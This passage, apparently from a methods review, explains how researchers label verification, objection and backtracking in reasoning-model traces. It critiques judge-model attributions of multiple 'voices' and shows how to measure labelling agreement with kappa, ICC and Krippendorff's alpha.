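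They also tested whether the categories could make a model reason better. For each category, they learned a change to the activations that would push the base model (the version before reasoning training) towards that behaviour. They used the reasoning model's activations to decide which change to apply and when. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model for models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models trained to imitate another model's traces, even though the categories scored about as well for both. So a list of categories can describe a model's sentences well without giving researchers a way to produce the same reasoning in its base model.

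### Labelling the links between steps

An objection is always an objection to something, and a check is a check of something. A label on a single step leaves out what the step refers to. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, record this by turning a trace into a graph. Each node is a sentence or part of one, with one of eight labels, such as Planning, Reasoning, Assumption or Reflection. Links run from earlier nodes to later ones and have 14 possible labels. These matter most for deliberation:

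- *Verify* links a claim to a plan to check it.
- *Backtrack* links a plan to an alternative plan.
- *Attack* links a claim to a later one that contradicts or corrects it.
- *Support* links a claim to a later one that reaches the same conclusion independently.
- *Positive*, *negative* and *uncertain* link a step to a comment on it.

For example, an annotator might split step 7 of the constructed trace into two nodes, both linked from step 6. "Check that each number is used once" would be a Planning node with a *verify* link, and "Yes" would be a Reflection node with a *positive* link.

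Lee and colleagues annotated 31 traces by hand, then used language models to annotate 1,260 more. These contained about 248,000 steps and came from five models working on mathematics, science and debate questions. Earlier research had concentrated on models checking a whole solution after reaching an answer. Lee and colleagues also counted *local verification*, in which a model notices a possible error partway through and deals with it within a few steps. On average, each trace contained 19.1 local verifications and 6.1 checks of a final answer, so counting only final checks would have missed about three-quarters of the total.

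In local checks where the model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the original step was correct 64% of the time and the corrected version 84%. The corrected versions also fed into a correct final answer more often (20%, compared with 5% for the originals).

This suggests that many mid-trace objections are useful. But if 64% of the original steps were already correct, the models often "corrected" steps that weren't wrong, and 80% of the corrected steps weren't linked to a correct answer in the graph. A language model judged whether steps were correct. Other language models drew the links, which matched the human annotations only moderately well. A link between a step and an answer also doesn't show that the answer depended on the step.

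The models' comments on their own steps were also an informative, though imperfect, sign of whether those steps were correct. In mathematics and science, 78.1% of the steps that reasoning models commented on positively were correct, compared with 66.2% of those with uncertain comments and 45.6% of those with negative ones, such as "This seems off".

In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of incorrect steps had no link to a final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% led to a right one.

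The graph also helps distinguish proof by contradiction from objection. In such a proof, a solver assumes something false in order to refute it, so the refutation looks like an objection even though the solver intended it from the start. The *attack* link in these cases starts from a node labelled Assumption, so an analyst can count them separately. Lee and colleagues found 161 such cases.

Labelling traces in this much detail takes many requests. Lee and colleagues used one request per node to find its incoming links, and QwQ-32B averaged 456 nodes on AIME problems, so finding the links takes about 456 requests per trace, in addition to labelling the nodes. They note that many studies need only part of the scheme.

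### Keyword rules

Keyword search is the detection method that needs the least computation. *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classed a step as reflection if it contained "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". It compared these labels with a judge model's on 28,413 steps from school mathematics problems.

The rule and the judge agreed on 87.3% of steps, but the judge labelled only 17.3% of steps as reflection, so a rule that never flagged anything would have agreed with it 82.7% of the time. Precision and recall are more useful here. The judge labelled 64.8% of the steps flagged by the rule as reflection (precision), and the rule flagged 59.0% of the steps that the judge labelled as reflection (recall).

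Part of the disagreement arises because Yan and colleagues told the judge to mark only the first step of each reflective passage, while the rule flags a keyword anywhere. If a model writes "double-check" in the second step of a passage, the match counts as a false alarm even though the model is reflecting. The rule's precision is probably higher than 64.8% if the aim is to find all reflective steps.

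One of their sample traces contains both kinds of error. An 8-billion-parameter model works out how much Janet earns from selling duck eggs. It writes, "Wait, so she uses 3 eggs in the morning", mentions the four that go into muffins, and adds the numbers. Nothing earlier is in doubt, so "Wait" is filler. Later it writes, "Wait, let me double-check my steps", and does so. It then recalculates the whole answer using letters for the quantities, "just to visualize it". This second calculation confirms the first but contains none of the four keywords.

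Objections can also lack marker words. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model counts six hydrogen atoms, then recounts and corrects the number to four without writing "Wait" or "But". A longer keyword list would find more objections, but it would still miss this one and would match more filler.

Sometimes a model checks a result without writing the check down. Early in training, the Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues studied wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without writing down these comparisons. It must have distinguished wrong results from right ones somehow. The number of written checks would have fallen during training even if the model was still checking every result.

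### Judge models and trained classifiers

A judge model can recognise filler and find objections that have no marker word, but its labels depend on how much of the trace it reads. Bogdan and colleagues gave their judge the whole trace, while Yan and colleagues gave theirs four steps at a time, with the two preceding steps for context. A judge that sees so few steps could easily mistake a recalculation for new work if the original result was thirty steps earlier.

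The judge's instructions must also specify whether a step can have more than one label. Pardinas and colleagues required exactly one, for the dominant behaviour. Bogdan and colleagues describe assigning each sentence to one category, but their prompt allows several. Single labels are simpler to count because the shares add up to 100%, but multiple labels suit deliberation better because a sentence like step 4 can do more than one thing.

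It also helps to have the judge identify the earlier step that a check or objection refers to. If it can't identify one, the step probably shouldn't have the label. This would remove much of the filler and show reviewers which earlier step to compare.

A trained classifier learns from existing labels and takes much less compute to run. The one in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* was trained on labelled sentences written by 15 models. It reads each sentence with the one before it, up to a total of 160 tokens, which is enough to interpret a "Yes" that follows a question but not to recognise that a calculation repeats one from the previous page.

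Bogdan and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations instead of its text. In principle this helps the classifier use context, because the activations for a sentence can carry information from everything before it. The classifier scored 0.71 on macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. It correctly identified 79% of uncertainty-management sentences. It did less well on self-checking sentences, labelling about one in ten as result consolidation and almost as many as uncertainty management.

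A trained classifier also learns the mistakes in its training labels. Bogdan and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o, so the 0.71 measures how well the classifier reproduces those labels. If GPT-4o misses a certain kind of objection, a classifier could miss it too and still get a perfect score.

A judge model is the sensible default for most studies. Keyword searches can find examples quickly, and a trained classifier is worth the effort when there are too many traces to label with a judge model.

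### One trace under two schemes

The table below labels the constructed trace with the eight categories of Pardinas and colleagues and the four conversational behaviours of Kim and colleagues. It treats each numbered step as one sentence. Kim and colleagues count behaviours over a whole trace, so the last column shows which steps would add to the count.

| Step | Text | Pardinas and colleagues' categories | Conversational behaviours |
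|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. | Problem setup | None |
| 2 | 30 + 3 - 4 = 29. | Forward reasoning | None |
| 3 | That misses 32. | Verification | None |
| 4 | Wait, 32 is 8 times 4, so can I get 8 from 25, 30 and 3? | Backward chaining | Perspective shift; asks a question |
| 5 | 30 - 25 + 3 = 8. | Forward reasoning | Answers the question in step 4 |
| 6 | So (30 - 25 + 3) x 4 = 32. | Forward reasoning | None |
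| 7 | Check that each number is used once. Yes. | Verification | None |
| 8 | But must every intermediate value be whole? 5, 8 and 32 are, so it holds. | Verification | Question and answer |

The conversational labels miss two of the three checks, steps 3 and 7, because the model doesn't ask a question or dispute a claim in either. (A judge might call step 3 a conflict, but the model never claimed in step 2 that 29 was the target.) Step 8 gets a label only because the model phrased it as a question. If the model had written "All intermediate values are whole", the same check would have received no conversational label.

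Under the single-label rule, step 4 is labelled as backward chaining, which fits best because the step works back from 32 to what would produce it. This leaves the trace with no backtracking label, even though the solver gave up on one approach and tried another. The conversational labels do record this change, as a perspective shift.

Pardinas and colleagues define the final answer as the last productive step. Step 6 looks like a final answer but doesn't qualify, because two checks follow it. If the model had stopped at step 6, the same sentence would have had a different label.

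### A definition to work from

Pardinas and colleagues tell their judge what the labels exclude as well as what they cover. Their most useful rule separates verification from backtracking. Verification includes the test and its result, even if the result is a failure. If the model then abandons the approach, that change is backtracking. This rule distinguishes step 3 from step 4.

These definitions keep that rule and add objections:

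| Label | Count a step if it | Don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Compares an earlier result with the problem, a known fact or another calculation, whether or not the result passes | A first calculation; a promise to check that the model doesn't carry out; a bare repetition of the result |
| Objection | Questions or disputes a particular earlier claim or approach, with or without a marker word | "Wait" before a routine step; general unease with no clear target; the planned refutation in a proof by contradiction |
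| Backtracking | Abandons a line of reasoning and starts again from an earlier point | A failed check by itself; the next item in a plan; a corrected slip within the same approach |

A step can have more than one label, and each label should include the number of the earlier step it refers to. In the constructed trace, step 3 verifies step 2, and step 7 verifies step 6. Step 4 backtracks from step 2. Step 8 has two labels because it raises an objection to step 6 and then checks it.

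Some cases will still be ambiguous. When a model tries one Countdown combination after another, an analyst could count each new attempt as backtracking or treat the whole search as a single approach. Both are defensible, but the choice could change the backtracking count from zero to dozens. It's best to settle such cases on a few practice traces and add the decisions to the judge's prompt before labelling the rest.

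## Attributing passages to different voices

Steps 7 and 8 of the constructed trace are both checks, but they may come from the same voice as the steps they check, just as one person can solve a puzzle and then look over the answer. To attribute passages to voices, an analyst has to decide which steps belong to the same viewpoint, and labels on individual steps aren't enough to determine this.

Kim and colleagues had a judge model make that decision. They collected answers to 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. The answers came from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The researchers prompted the instruction-tuned models to write out their reasoning too.

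### How the judge finds voices

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a whole trace and does four things:

1. It counts the voices.
2. It fills in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each voice, answering as if it were that voice.
3. It writes a short description of each voice's expertise, such as "Software Engineer focusing on algorithmic efficiency".
4. It lists the turns in order. For each turn it gives the number of the voice and copies the first ten words exactly, so that a program can find the place in the trace and assign everything up to the next turn to that voice.

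The questionnaire is a short test of the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry) and openness. Each trait has two items, scored from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). The trait score is the mean of the two items, after reversing the score of any item that describes the opposite of the trait. For example, agreeing that a voice "tends to find fault with others" lowers its agreeableness score.

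The rest of the analysis depends on how many voices the judge counts. Kim and colleagues call a voice a perspective and define it as "a distinct cognitive perspective or reasoning role". The signs listed in their prompt include words like "but", "wait" and "actually", corrections, a move to another subproblem, and a change in the kind of work, such as from calculation to verification. The judge must treat each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives.

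Taken literally, this means that almost any trace with a check in it has at least two voices, so the number of voices is partly a count of deliberative moves.

### Measuring how different the voices are

For each trait *j*, personality diversity is the standard deviation of the scores across the voices in one trace:

P(j) = √[ (1/N) Σ (v(i,j) - v̄(j))² ],

where N is the number of voices, v(i,j) is the score of voice *i* on trait *j*, and v̄(j) is the mean score.

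Expertise diversity uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. A small model called EmbeddingGemma-300M embeds each voice's description, and the measure records how far these embeddings lie from their average, the centroid ē:

E = √[ (1/N) Σ (1 - cos(e(i), ē)) ].

The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. (In their text, Kim and colleagues call this measure the mean cosine distance, but their formula takes the square root of that mean.)

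Suppose a judge splits the constructed trace into a solver and a checker and scores their agreeableness at 4 and 1.5. The mean is 2.75 and each score is 1.25 away from it, so P is 1.25. With two voices, P is always half the gap between the scores. If both voices score 5 for conscientiousness, P for that trait is 0.

Suppose the embeddings of their two descriptions have equal length and are 60° apart. The centroid is then 30° from each. The cosine of 30° is 0.866, so both distances are 0.134, and E = √0.134 = 0.37. Following the text instead of the formula would give 0.13.

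If the judge had found only one voice, both measures would be 0 by definition. Splitting the trace therefore raises agreeableness diversity from 0 to 1.25 in this example, even though no one has shown that the split is correct.

### Five chemists and seven writers

One of the published examples is a DeepSeek-R1 trace about a four-step chemical synthesis. The question asks how many chemically distinct hydrogen atoms the final product has. The judge found five voices. The last row of this table is calculated from its scores with the formula for P:

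| Voice | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | Breaks the problem down and predicts each reaction |
| Associative expert | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | Recalls similar reactions |
| Visualiser | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | Struggles to build and name the molecules |
| Critical verifier | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Re-examines assumptions and looks for errors |
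| Pragmatist | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | Considers the answer options and decides |
| Diversity, P | 0.73 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.47 | 0.84 | |

The passages do differ. In one turn, the verifier corrects an analogy the associative expert had just drawn, noting that the compound is "not benzene". But most of the verifier's turns simply open with "But" or "Actually", and some check nothing. One reads in full, "But with two equivalents, likely two additions." This continues the planner's reasoning, and without the "But" it could easily have been attributed to the planner.

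The expertise measure also has a problem, in that a trace can score highly on expertise diversity without drawing on more than one field. All five voices described here are doing chemistry, and their descriptions differ mainly in cognitive function, because the prompt asks for each voice's "domain expertise and cognitive function" together.

In another example, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." The judge found seven voices, including a creative ideator, who proposes alternatives, and a semantic fidelity checker, who objects that a draft has added the idea of "deep-seated" hatred. The model rejected one draft because it "might be too plain", and soon afterwards wrote that another "might be too strong". The judge attributed these two remarks to different voices, though one editor could easily make both.

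The published division of this trace also mistakenly includes about a dozen sentences twice, first split among five voices and then as a single long turn by one of them. The ten-word rule probably caused this. The model wrote two suggestions that begin "Alternatively, we can use: 'I threw my hatred into the" and differ only after the tenth word. A program looking for the later one would stop at the earlier one and assign everything in between to the wrong voice. Reasoning models often repeat themselves, so this could happen often. Numbering the sentences in advance, as when a model cuts a trace into steps, would prevent it.

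DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned counterpart of DeepSeek-R1, got a single voice on both problems. (The paper describes its chemistry voice as an expert in creative writing, word for word the same as its voice in the rewriting task. This is presumably a copying error.)

### A test on human debates

To test whether the judge can tell speakers apart, Kim and colleagues used transcripts of 1,196 human debates from the Intelligence Squared Debates Corpus, each with two to eight participants. They removed the speaker labels, joined the speeches into one block of text, and gave the judge the same tasks.

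The judge's count of speakers had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the true number, and its count of turns had a correlation of 0.89. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so debates with more speakers or turns usually got higher counts. It doesn't measure whether the counts were right, so a judge that always reported one speaker too many would still have a correlation of 1.

The researchers also measured how many tokens the judge assigned to the correct speaker. The judge calls its voices 1, 2 and so on, so they first had to work out which voice corresponded to which person. Take a debate of 100 tokens between Ana and Ben:

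| | Ana's tokens | Ben's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Voice 1 | 10 | 35 |
| Voice 2 | 45 | 10 |

Pairing voice 1 with Ana and voice 2 with Ben makes 20 of the 100 tokens correct, while the opposite pairing makes 80 correct. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, finds the one-to-one pairing with the most correct tokens, so the judge's accuracy here is 80%.

One-to-one pairing also penalises a judge for splitting one speaker across several voices. If the judge had moved 15 of Ana's 45 tokens in voice 2 to a third voice, only one of those voices could be paired with Ana, so the 15 tokens would count as errors and accuracy would fall to 65%. Assigning the whole debate to one voice would score 55%, because Ana spoke 55 of the 100 tokens.

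With two speakers, the judge's accuracy was 82%. It fell to 76% with three and 69% with four, still well above the random baseline. Kim and colleagues also calculated an average accuracy of 73%, weighted by how often the judge found each number of voices in the models' traces. Every debate in the corpus has more than one speaker, so the corpus can't be used to measure the judge's accuracy on traces in which it found a single voice.

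The diversity of the judge's descriptions of expertise had a correlation of 0.55 with the diversity of the participants' real biographies. The judge can to some degree distinguish debates among varied experts from debates among similar ones, but it makes many errors.

These results are good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro can separate real speakers. They also show that it doesn't follow the prompt entirely literally. Debaters correct themselves and change subject too, and if Gemini had started a new voice each time they did, its token accuracy would have been much lower.

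### What the debates can't test

A reasoning trace has no ground truth for the number of voices, unlike a debate, which has a fixed number of speakers regardless of how many the judge finds. If the judge reports five voices in a chemistry solution, there is no correct number to check that count against.

Every text in the corpus has at least two speakers, so the corpus can't show how often the judge would split a monologue into several voices. This is the most serious gap, because the central claim about reasoning models is that their traces contain several voices, and the obvious alternative is that they contain one voice that changes its mind.

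Debates also contain clues that traces lack, such as moderators' interjections and one-minute warnings, which make it much easier to see where a speaker stops. The segmentation prompt includes an instruction to treat these as separate segments. The judge may also have read some of the transcripts, with names attached, during training.

Single-author texts, such as essays that raise and answer objections, would supply the missing baseline. Transcripts of students thinking aloud while they solve mathematics problems, like those Schoenfeld studied, would be better than essays because they are more like traces and each is known to have a single speaker. If the judge finds an average of three voices in the students' transcripts, an average of three in a model's traces is not evidence of anything beyond ordinary problem-solving.

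An analyst could test how much the judge relies on the exchange between passages by putting the spans of a trace in random order and running the judge again. An objection would then no longer follow the claim it disputes, so if the judge still finds the same voices with the same personalities, it is probably reacting to the wording of each span. Deleting words such as "but" and "actually" from the original trace would test more directly whether the judge is reacting to wording.

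The judge should also process each trace several times. The one-to-one matching used to compare its attributions with the true speakers can also compare its attributions across runs. A second judge from another developer should then process the same traces. If the two judges agree with each other about as closely as each agrees with itself, the attributions at least don't depend on which of the two models is used. Both judges could still tend to split monologues into several voices, so the single-author baseline is still needed.

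The personality scores need more work than the rest. The judge's accuracy in separating speakers doesn't show that it can describe their personalities, and the debate test has no personality questionnaires to compare with its answers. In one Countdown example, Kim and colleagues describe a voice as high in extraversion, but their supplement gives neither of that trace's two voices an extraversion score above 2 out of 5.

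They do offer some indirect evidence. They fed traces from four models into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder to find which patterns became active. DeepSeek-R1's traces activated a wider range of personality-related patterns than the instruction-tuned models' traces did. But this measures variety across a whole trace, so it can't show that the judge described any particular voice correctly.

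It also depends on a language model to decide, from a short description, whether a pattern is related to personality. In lists from a related experiment with a different autoencoder, a pattern for gambling vocabulary counted as personality-related. Pattern 26139 appears twice in those lists, described once as responding to phrases about social interaction and once as responding to mathematical concepts involving integers. The second description seems more likely to apply in a number puzzle.

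### Diversity in two reasoning models

Judging by a chart in the paper, the judge found about three voices per trace in the two reasoning models and about 1.4 in the instruction-tuned ones. Kim and colleagues then compared the diversity of the voices, adjusting the personality results for how many there were. Positive numbers mean more diversity in the reasoning model:

| Diversity in | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
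|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.103 | +0.253 |
| Agreeableness | +0.297 | +0.490 |
| Neuroticism | +0.567 | +0.825 |
| Openness | +0.110 | +0.268 |
| Conscientiousness | -0.291 | -0.402 |
| Expertise | +0.179 | +0.250 |

Both pairs of models show the same pattern, and with thousands of problems, chance can't plausibly explain any of the differences. The adjustment for the number of voices matters because P is 0 whenever there is only one voice, which must have been common in the instruction-tuned models. A simple adjustment may not remove this effect completely, but whatever remains should push all five traits in the same direction, so it can't easily explain why conscientiousness moved the other way.

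Kim and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models' voices disagree with and challenge one another more, and that all of them are diligent. They note that this resembles findings on human teams, where varied extraversion and neuroticism tend to help performance and varied conscientiousness tends to hurt it.

A simpler explanation is that reasoning models write more objections and express more doubt. A judge that assigns the objections to one voice will agree that this voice "tends to find fault with others", which lowers its agreeableness score. If another voice gets the hesitations, the judge will agree that it "gets nervous easily", which raises its neuroticism score. These two traits show the largest increases in variation between voices. Nearly every voice in a long solution also seems to be doing "a thorough job", so conscientiousness has little room to vary.

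If this is right, the personality results mostly restate the conversational labels in personality terms. Analysts could test this by giving the judge the same solutions with the doubts and objections reworded as neutral checks. For example, "Wait, that can't be right, because the total is 14" would become "The total is 14, so this result is incorrect". The reasoning would stay the same, so the differences in personality should remain if they reflect more than tone.

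### What a voice might be

Even if the judge passed all these tests and found more voices in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in one person's notes, it would remain unclear what the voices are.

The model might be simulating people in conversation. Language models can write dialogue for invented characters, and training on checkable answers could have taught some of them to use this ability to solve problems. Kim and colleagues often favour this reading, writing that the model "appears to reason by simulating internal societies". Their abstract on Google's research site has "complex, multi-agent interactions", whereas the January 2026 version has "multi-agent-like interactions". The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"* is more literal, describing voices essentially arguing with each other inside the reasoning process.

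The model might instead have learned patterns of speech from human writing, such as following "but" or "wait" with a correction. If corrections lead to more right answers, reinforcement learning will strengthen the habit, whether or not any characters are involved. Using "we" may be another such pattern. Kim and colleagues interpret "we" in a Countdown trace as a sign that two personas recognise themselves as a group, but a mathematics textbook with a single author also uses phrases like "we need to find".

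The resemblance to dialogue may also be a by-product, because any process that proposes candidates and tests them will produce proposals followed by evaluations. If a chess program printed its search in English, it might write, "Take the knight. But then the queen is lost. Move the rook instead." This looks like an exchange between a player and a critic, though the program has only a search procedure.

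Kim and colleagues say they don't take sides on whether traces are discourse among simulated human groups or "a computational mind's simulation of such discourse". Both options involve simulated discourse, so their neutrality is limited. They argue that the conversational structure isn't merely stylistic, mainly because steering and training experiments linked it to accuracy. But a speech pattern that reliably triggers a correction would also improve accuracy, so those results alone can't establish that there are interlocutors.

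Consistent traits and commitments from one turn to the next would be better evidence of a simulated character, since a stock phrase can recur without them. To test for this consistency, an analyst could remove the opening words from every turn, show a second judge half of each voice's turns, and ask which voice wrote each remaining turn. If the judge did no better than guessing, the voices would differ in little more than their opening words. A good score would need a further check, since the judge might recognise a voice only because it always handles the same part of the problem.

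*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses a model's activations to track personas, instead of dividing the text among voices. The researchers compare the activations of open-weight reasoning models under contrasting conditions to find a direction for each of several personas. They then measure how closely the activations at each step of a trace align with each direction. A step can therefore score highly for two personas at once, or for none, whereas the judge in the earlier procedure must choose one voice.

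The result is a set of curves that rise and fall over the trace. The researchers call this signal a polylogue and state that the term doesn't imply that the model contains discrete agents or voices. The method avoids the question of how many voices there are, but its results depend on which personas the researchers chose. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so it can't be used on hosted models.

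### One, two or three voices

The constructed trace is short enough to compare different attributions directly.

This trace has one voice. The same solver tries a sum, sees that it fails, finds a better approach and checks the result. The steps contain no argument between opposing positions. Even the worry about whole numbers in step 8 is one a careful solver might have about their own work.

The earlier reading has *two voices*, a solver in steps 1 to 6 and a checker in steps 7 and 8. The solver only looks for a solution, and the checker only tests whether it follows the rules. Step 3 ("That misses 32") belongs to the solver because it is part of trying out a sum. The judge divided a real Countdown trace in a similar way, attributing remarks such as "This equals 37, not 14" to a methodical calculator and comments on how the search was going to a second voice.

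With three voices, a calculator writes steps 1, 2, 5 and 6. A strategist writes step 4, which works backwards from the target, and a critic writes steps 3, 7 and 8, which all test something. This division is closest to the wording of the prompt, where a shift from calculation to verification is a sign of a new perspective. It also resembles the judge's division of the chemistry trace.

The one-to-one matching can measure how far these readings agree, counting each step as one unit:

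| Readings compared | Steps that match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One voice and two voices | 1 to 6 | 75% |
| Two voices and three voices | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 75% |
| One voice and three voices | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 50% |

The judge's average accuracy on the debates was 73%. A judge could reach that level and still be wrong about whether a trace has one voice or two, or two or three, because two readings can agree on three-quarters of the steps while disagreeing about the number of voices.

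For this reason, a study should report the range of counts across repeated runs and judges, along with the exact definition of a voice. A stricter definition would also help, such as one that requires a second voice to dispute something the first claimed or assumed. Under that rule, the constructed trace has two voices, because step 8 contains an objection to the solution in step 6. Step 7 is only a check, so an analyst would reassign it to the solver.

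## Checking the labels and comparing models fairly

A judge model labels every step, even if it can't apply the definition reliably. To check its reliability, people have to label some of the same steps and compare their labels with the model's. As with the keyword rule for reflection, raw agreement can be high simply because most steps in a trace aren't deliberative.

### Agreement beyond chance

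Suppose two people read the same 200 steps and flag the ones that contain an objection:

| | Second labeller flags the step | Second labeller doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller flags the step | 12 | 8 |
| First labeller doesn't | 8 | 172 |

They agree on 184 of the 200 steps, or 92%. But each of them flags only 10% of the steps. If they flagged steps at random at that rate, both would flag 1% of them and both would pass over 81%, so they would agree 82% of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, p(o), exceeds the agreement expected by chance, p(e):

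κ = (p(o) - p(e)) / (1 - p(e)) = (0.92 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.56 is consistent with the table's figures for objections, where one labeller flags only 60% of the steps that the other flags. The keyword rule that Yan and colleagues tested agrees with their judge about as well, with a kappa of about 0.54.

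If a step can have several labels, each label needs its own kappa.

### From a pilot to a test set

The usual procedure starts with a codebook, which defines each label and gives examples. Two people separately label a small pilot sample with it, then discuss their disagreements and revise the definitions. They then label a larger, new sample without consulting each other. The researchers use part of this sample to choose a judge model and prompt, and keep the rest for a final test.

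Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in *BIASTRACE*, which studies what kinds of reasoning precede a stereotyped answer. It uses BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Many of the questions give too little information to choose between the people, so the right answer is "unknown". The labels for the reasoning include making an unsupported assumption about a group, acknowledging possible bias, and *overthinking*, which means repeated second-guessing or returning to the same answer options more than three times.

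Two of the researchers labelled a pilot of 12 traces. Their kappa was 0.40 for overthinking and 0.00 for reflecting on the purpose of the question. After they revised the codebook, these rose to 0.82 and 1.00. But they calculated the new figures on the same 12 traces, so the improvement shows only that they had settled those cases. The new definitions might not work as well on others. The same two people then labelled about 100 traces independently. Ramineni and colleagues call the agreement strong, but the figures they give for agreement between people are from the pilot.

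They used 21 of the labelled traces to compare judges and prompts, kept 86 for testing, and chose DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. These are its results for each label:

| Label | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge about a group | 94% | 0.84 |
| Group assumption | 84% | 0.65 |
| Overthinking | 83% | 0.64 |
| Reflection on the question | 84% | 0.64 |
| Bias acknowledgement | 84% | 0.46 |
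| Outside knowledge about the topic | 64% | 0.30 |
| Missing logic | 49% | 0.18 |
| Unresolved | 77% | 0.07 |

Three of these labels have the same raw agreement, 84%, but their kappas range from 0.46 to 0.65. For "unresolved", agreement of 77% is barely better than chance. Reporting only the average kappa, 0.47, would have hidden the scores of the best and worst labels.

Ramineni and colleagues dropped the last two labels because their kappas were below 0.3. This was sensible, though 0.3 is a lenient threshold and the label for outside knowledge about the topic only just met it. The table also covers all the labelled traces, including the 21 used to help select the judge, so it isn't a fully held-out test. Reporting only the 86 held-out traces would have avoided this.

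### Agreement on counts

The judge that Kim and colleagues used returns counts, for which researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation that comes from differences between traces and not from disagreement between raters:

ICC = variance between traces / (variance between traces + error variance).

Kim and colleagues used a version called ICC(3,1), which they would estimate as

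ICC(3,1) = (MS(T) - MS(E)) / (MS(T) + (k - 1) MS(E)),

where *k* is the number of raters, MS(T) is the mean square between traces, and MS(E) is the mean square left after removing each trace's average and each rater's average.

This version of the ICC subtracts each rater's average, so it ignores constant differences between raters. If a person counts 1, 3 and 5 objections in three traces and a judge counts 3, 5 and 7, the ICC is a perfect 1. That is acceptable for ranking models, but it doesn't support a claim about how many objections a typical trace contains. The ICC also depends on how much the traces vary, even if the raters' errors stay the same size. With an error variance of 1, the ICC is 0.9 if the variance between traces is 9, and 0.5 if that variance is 1.

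Kim and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, their judge, with one human rater and with GPT-5.2:

| Category | Gemini and the human rater | Gemini and GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.634 | 0.856 |
| Perspective shift | 0.737 | 0.849 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 0.864 | 0.912 |
| Reconciliation | 0.664 | 0.804 |
| Verification | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Backtracking | 0.921 | 0.829 |
| Subgoal setting | 0.559 | 0.810 |
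| Backward chaining | 0.578 | 0.756 |
| Asking | 0.836 | 0.939 |
| Giving | 0.666 | 0.864 |
| Positive roles | 0.870 | 0.939 |
| Negative roles | 0.779 | 0.838 |

The judge agreed well with the human rater on verification, backtracking and conflict, but much less on subgoal setting and backward chaining. With only one human rater, we can't tell whether the judge applied these two labels badly or whether two people would have disagreed just as much.

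The sample was also small, with 30 traces from general reasoning problems and 50 from a 3-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. For 80 traces, a rough 95% interval around an ICC of 0.559 is 0.39 to 0.69. The reinforcement learning traces may also have made verification look easier to count than it usually is. If most of them were attempts at Countdown, their checks would mostly resemble "This equals 164, not 14", which is easy to spot. The number of such checks can range from almost none in a quick success to a great many in a failed search, and that spread raises the ICC, so the figure of 0.981 may not hold for a chemistry problem.

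All of these figures compare totals, so two raters who each find three questions in a trace count as agreeing perfectly, even if they picked different sentences.

### When judges agree with one another

In 11 of the 12 categories, Gemini agreed more closely with GPT-5.2 than with the human rater. This could mean that the models count more carefully than a person does, or that they make the same mistakes.

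Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found a similar pattern in legal reasoning. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. Three senior law students and three judge models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then rated the assessments GPT-5.4 showed its user, not its hidden reasoning trace, but checking these ratings raises the same problems.

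The raters scored how thoroughly each assessment handled four steps of the Court's reasoning, and how concise it was overall. Raina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but can handle several raters and ordered scales:

| Score | Alpha among the three students | Alpha among the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.09 | 0.41 |
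| Conciseness | 0.11 | 0.08 |

On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another much more than the students did. But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, with coefficients ranging from 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but not a valid substitute for people.

The first half of that conclusion holds only for comprehensiveness, since the judges barely agreed on conciseness. The second half is less certain than it looks, because the students' average is itself noisy. If a single student's scores have a reliability of 0.09, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that measured true quality perfectly would then have an expected correlation of only about 0.48 with that average, so 0.33 isn't so bad. The study is a good reason not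 to treat agreement between judges as proof that they are right, but it can't establish how wrong these judges were.

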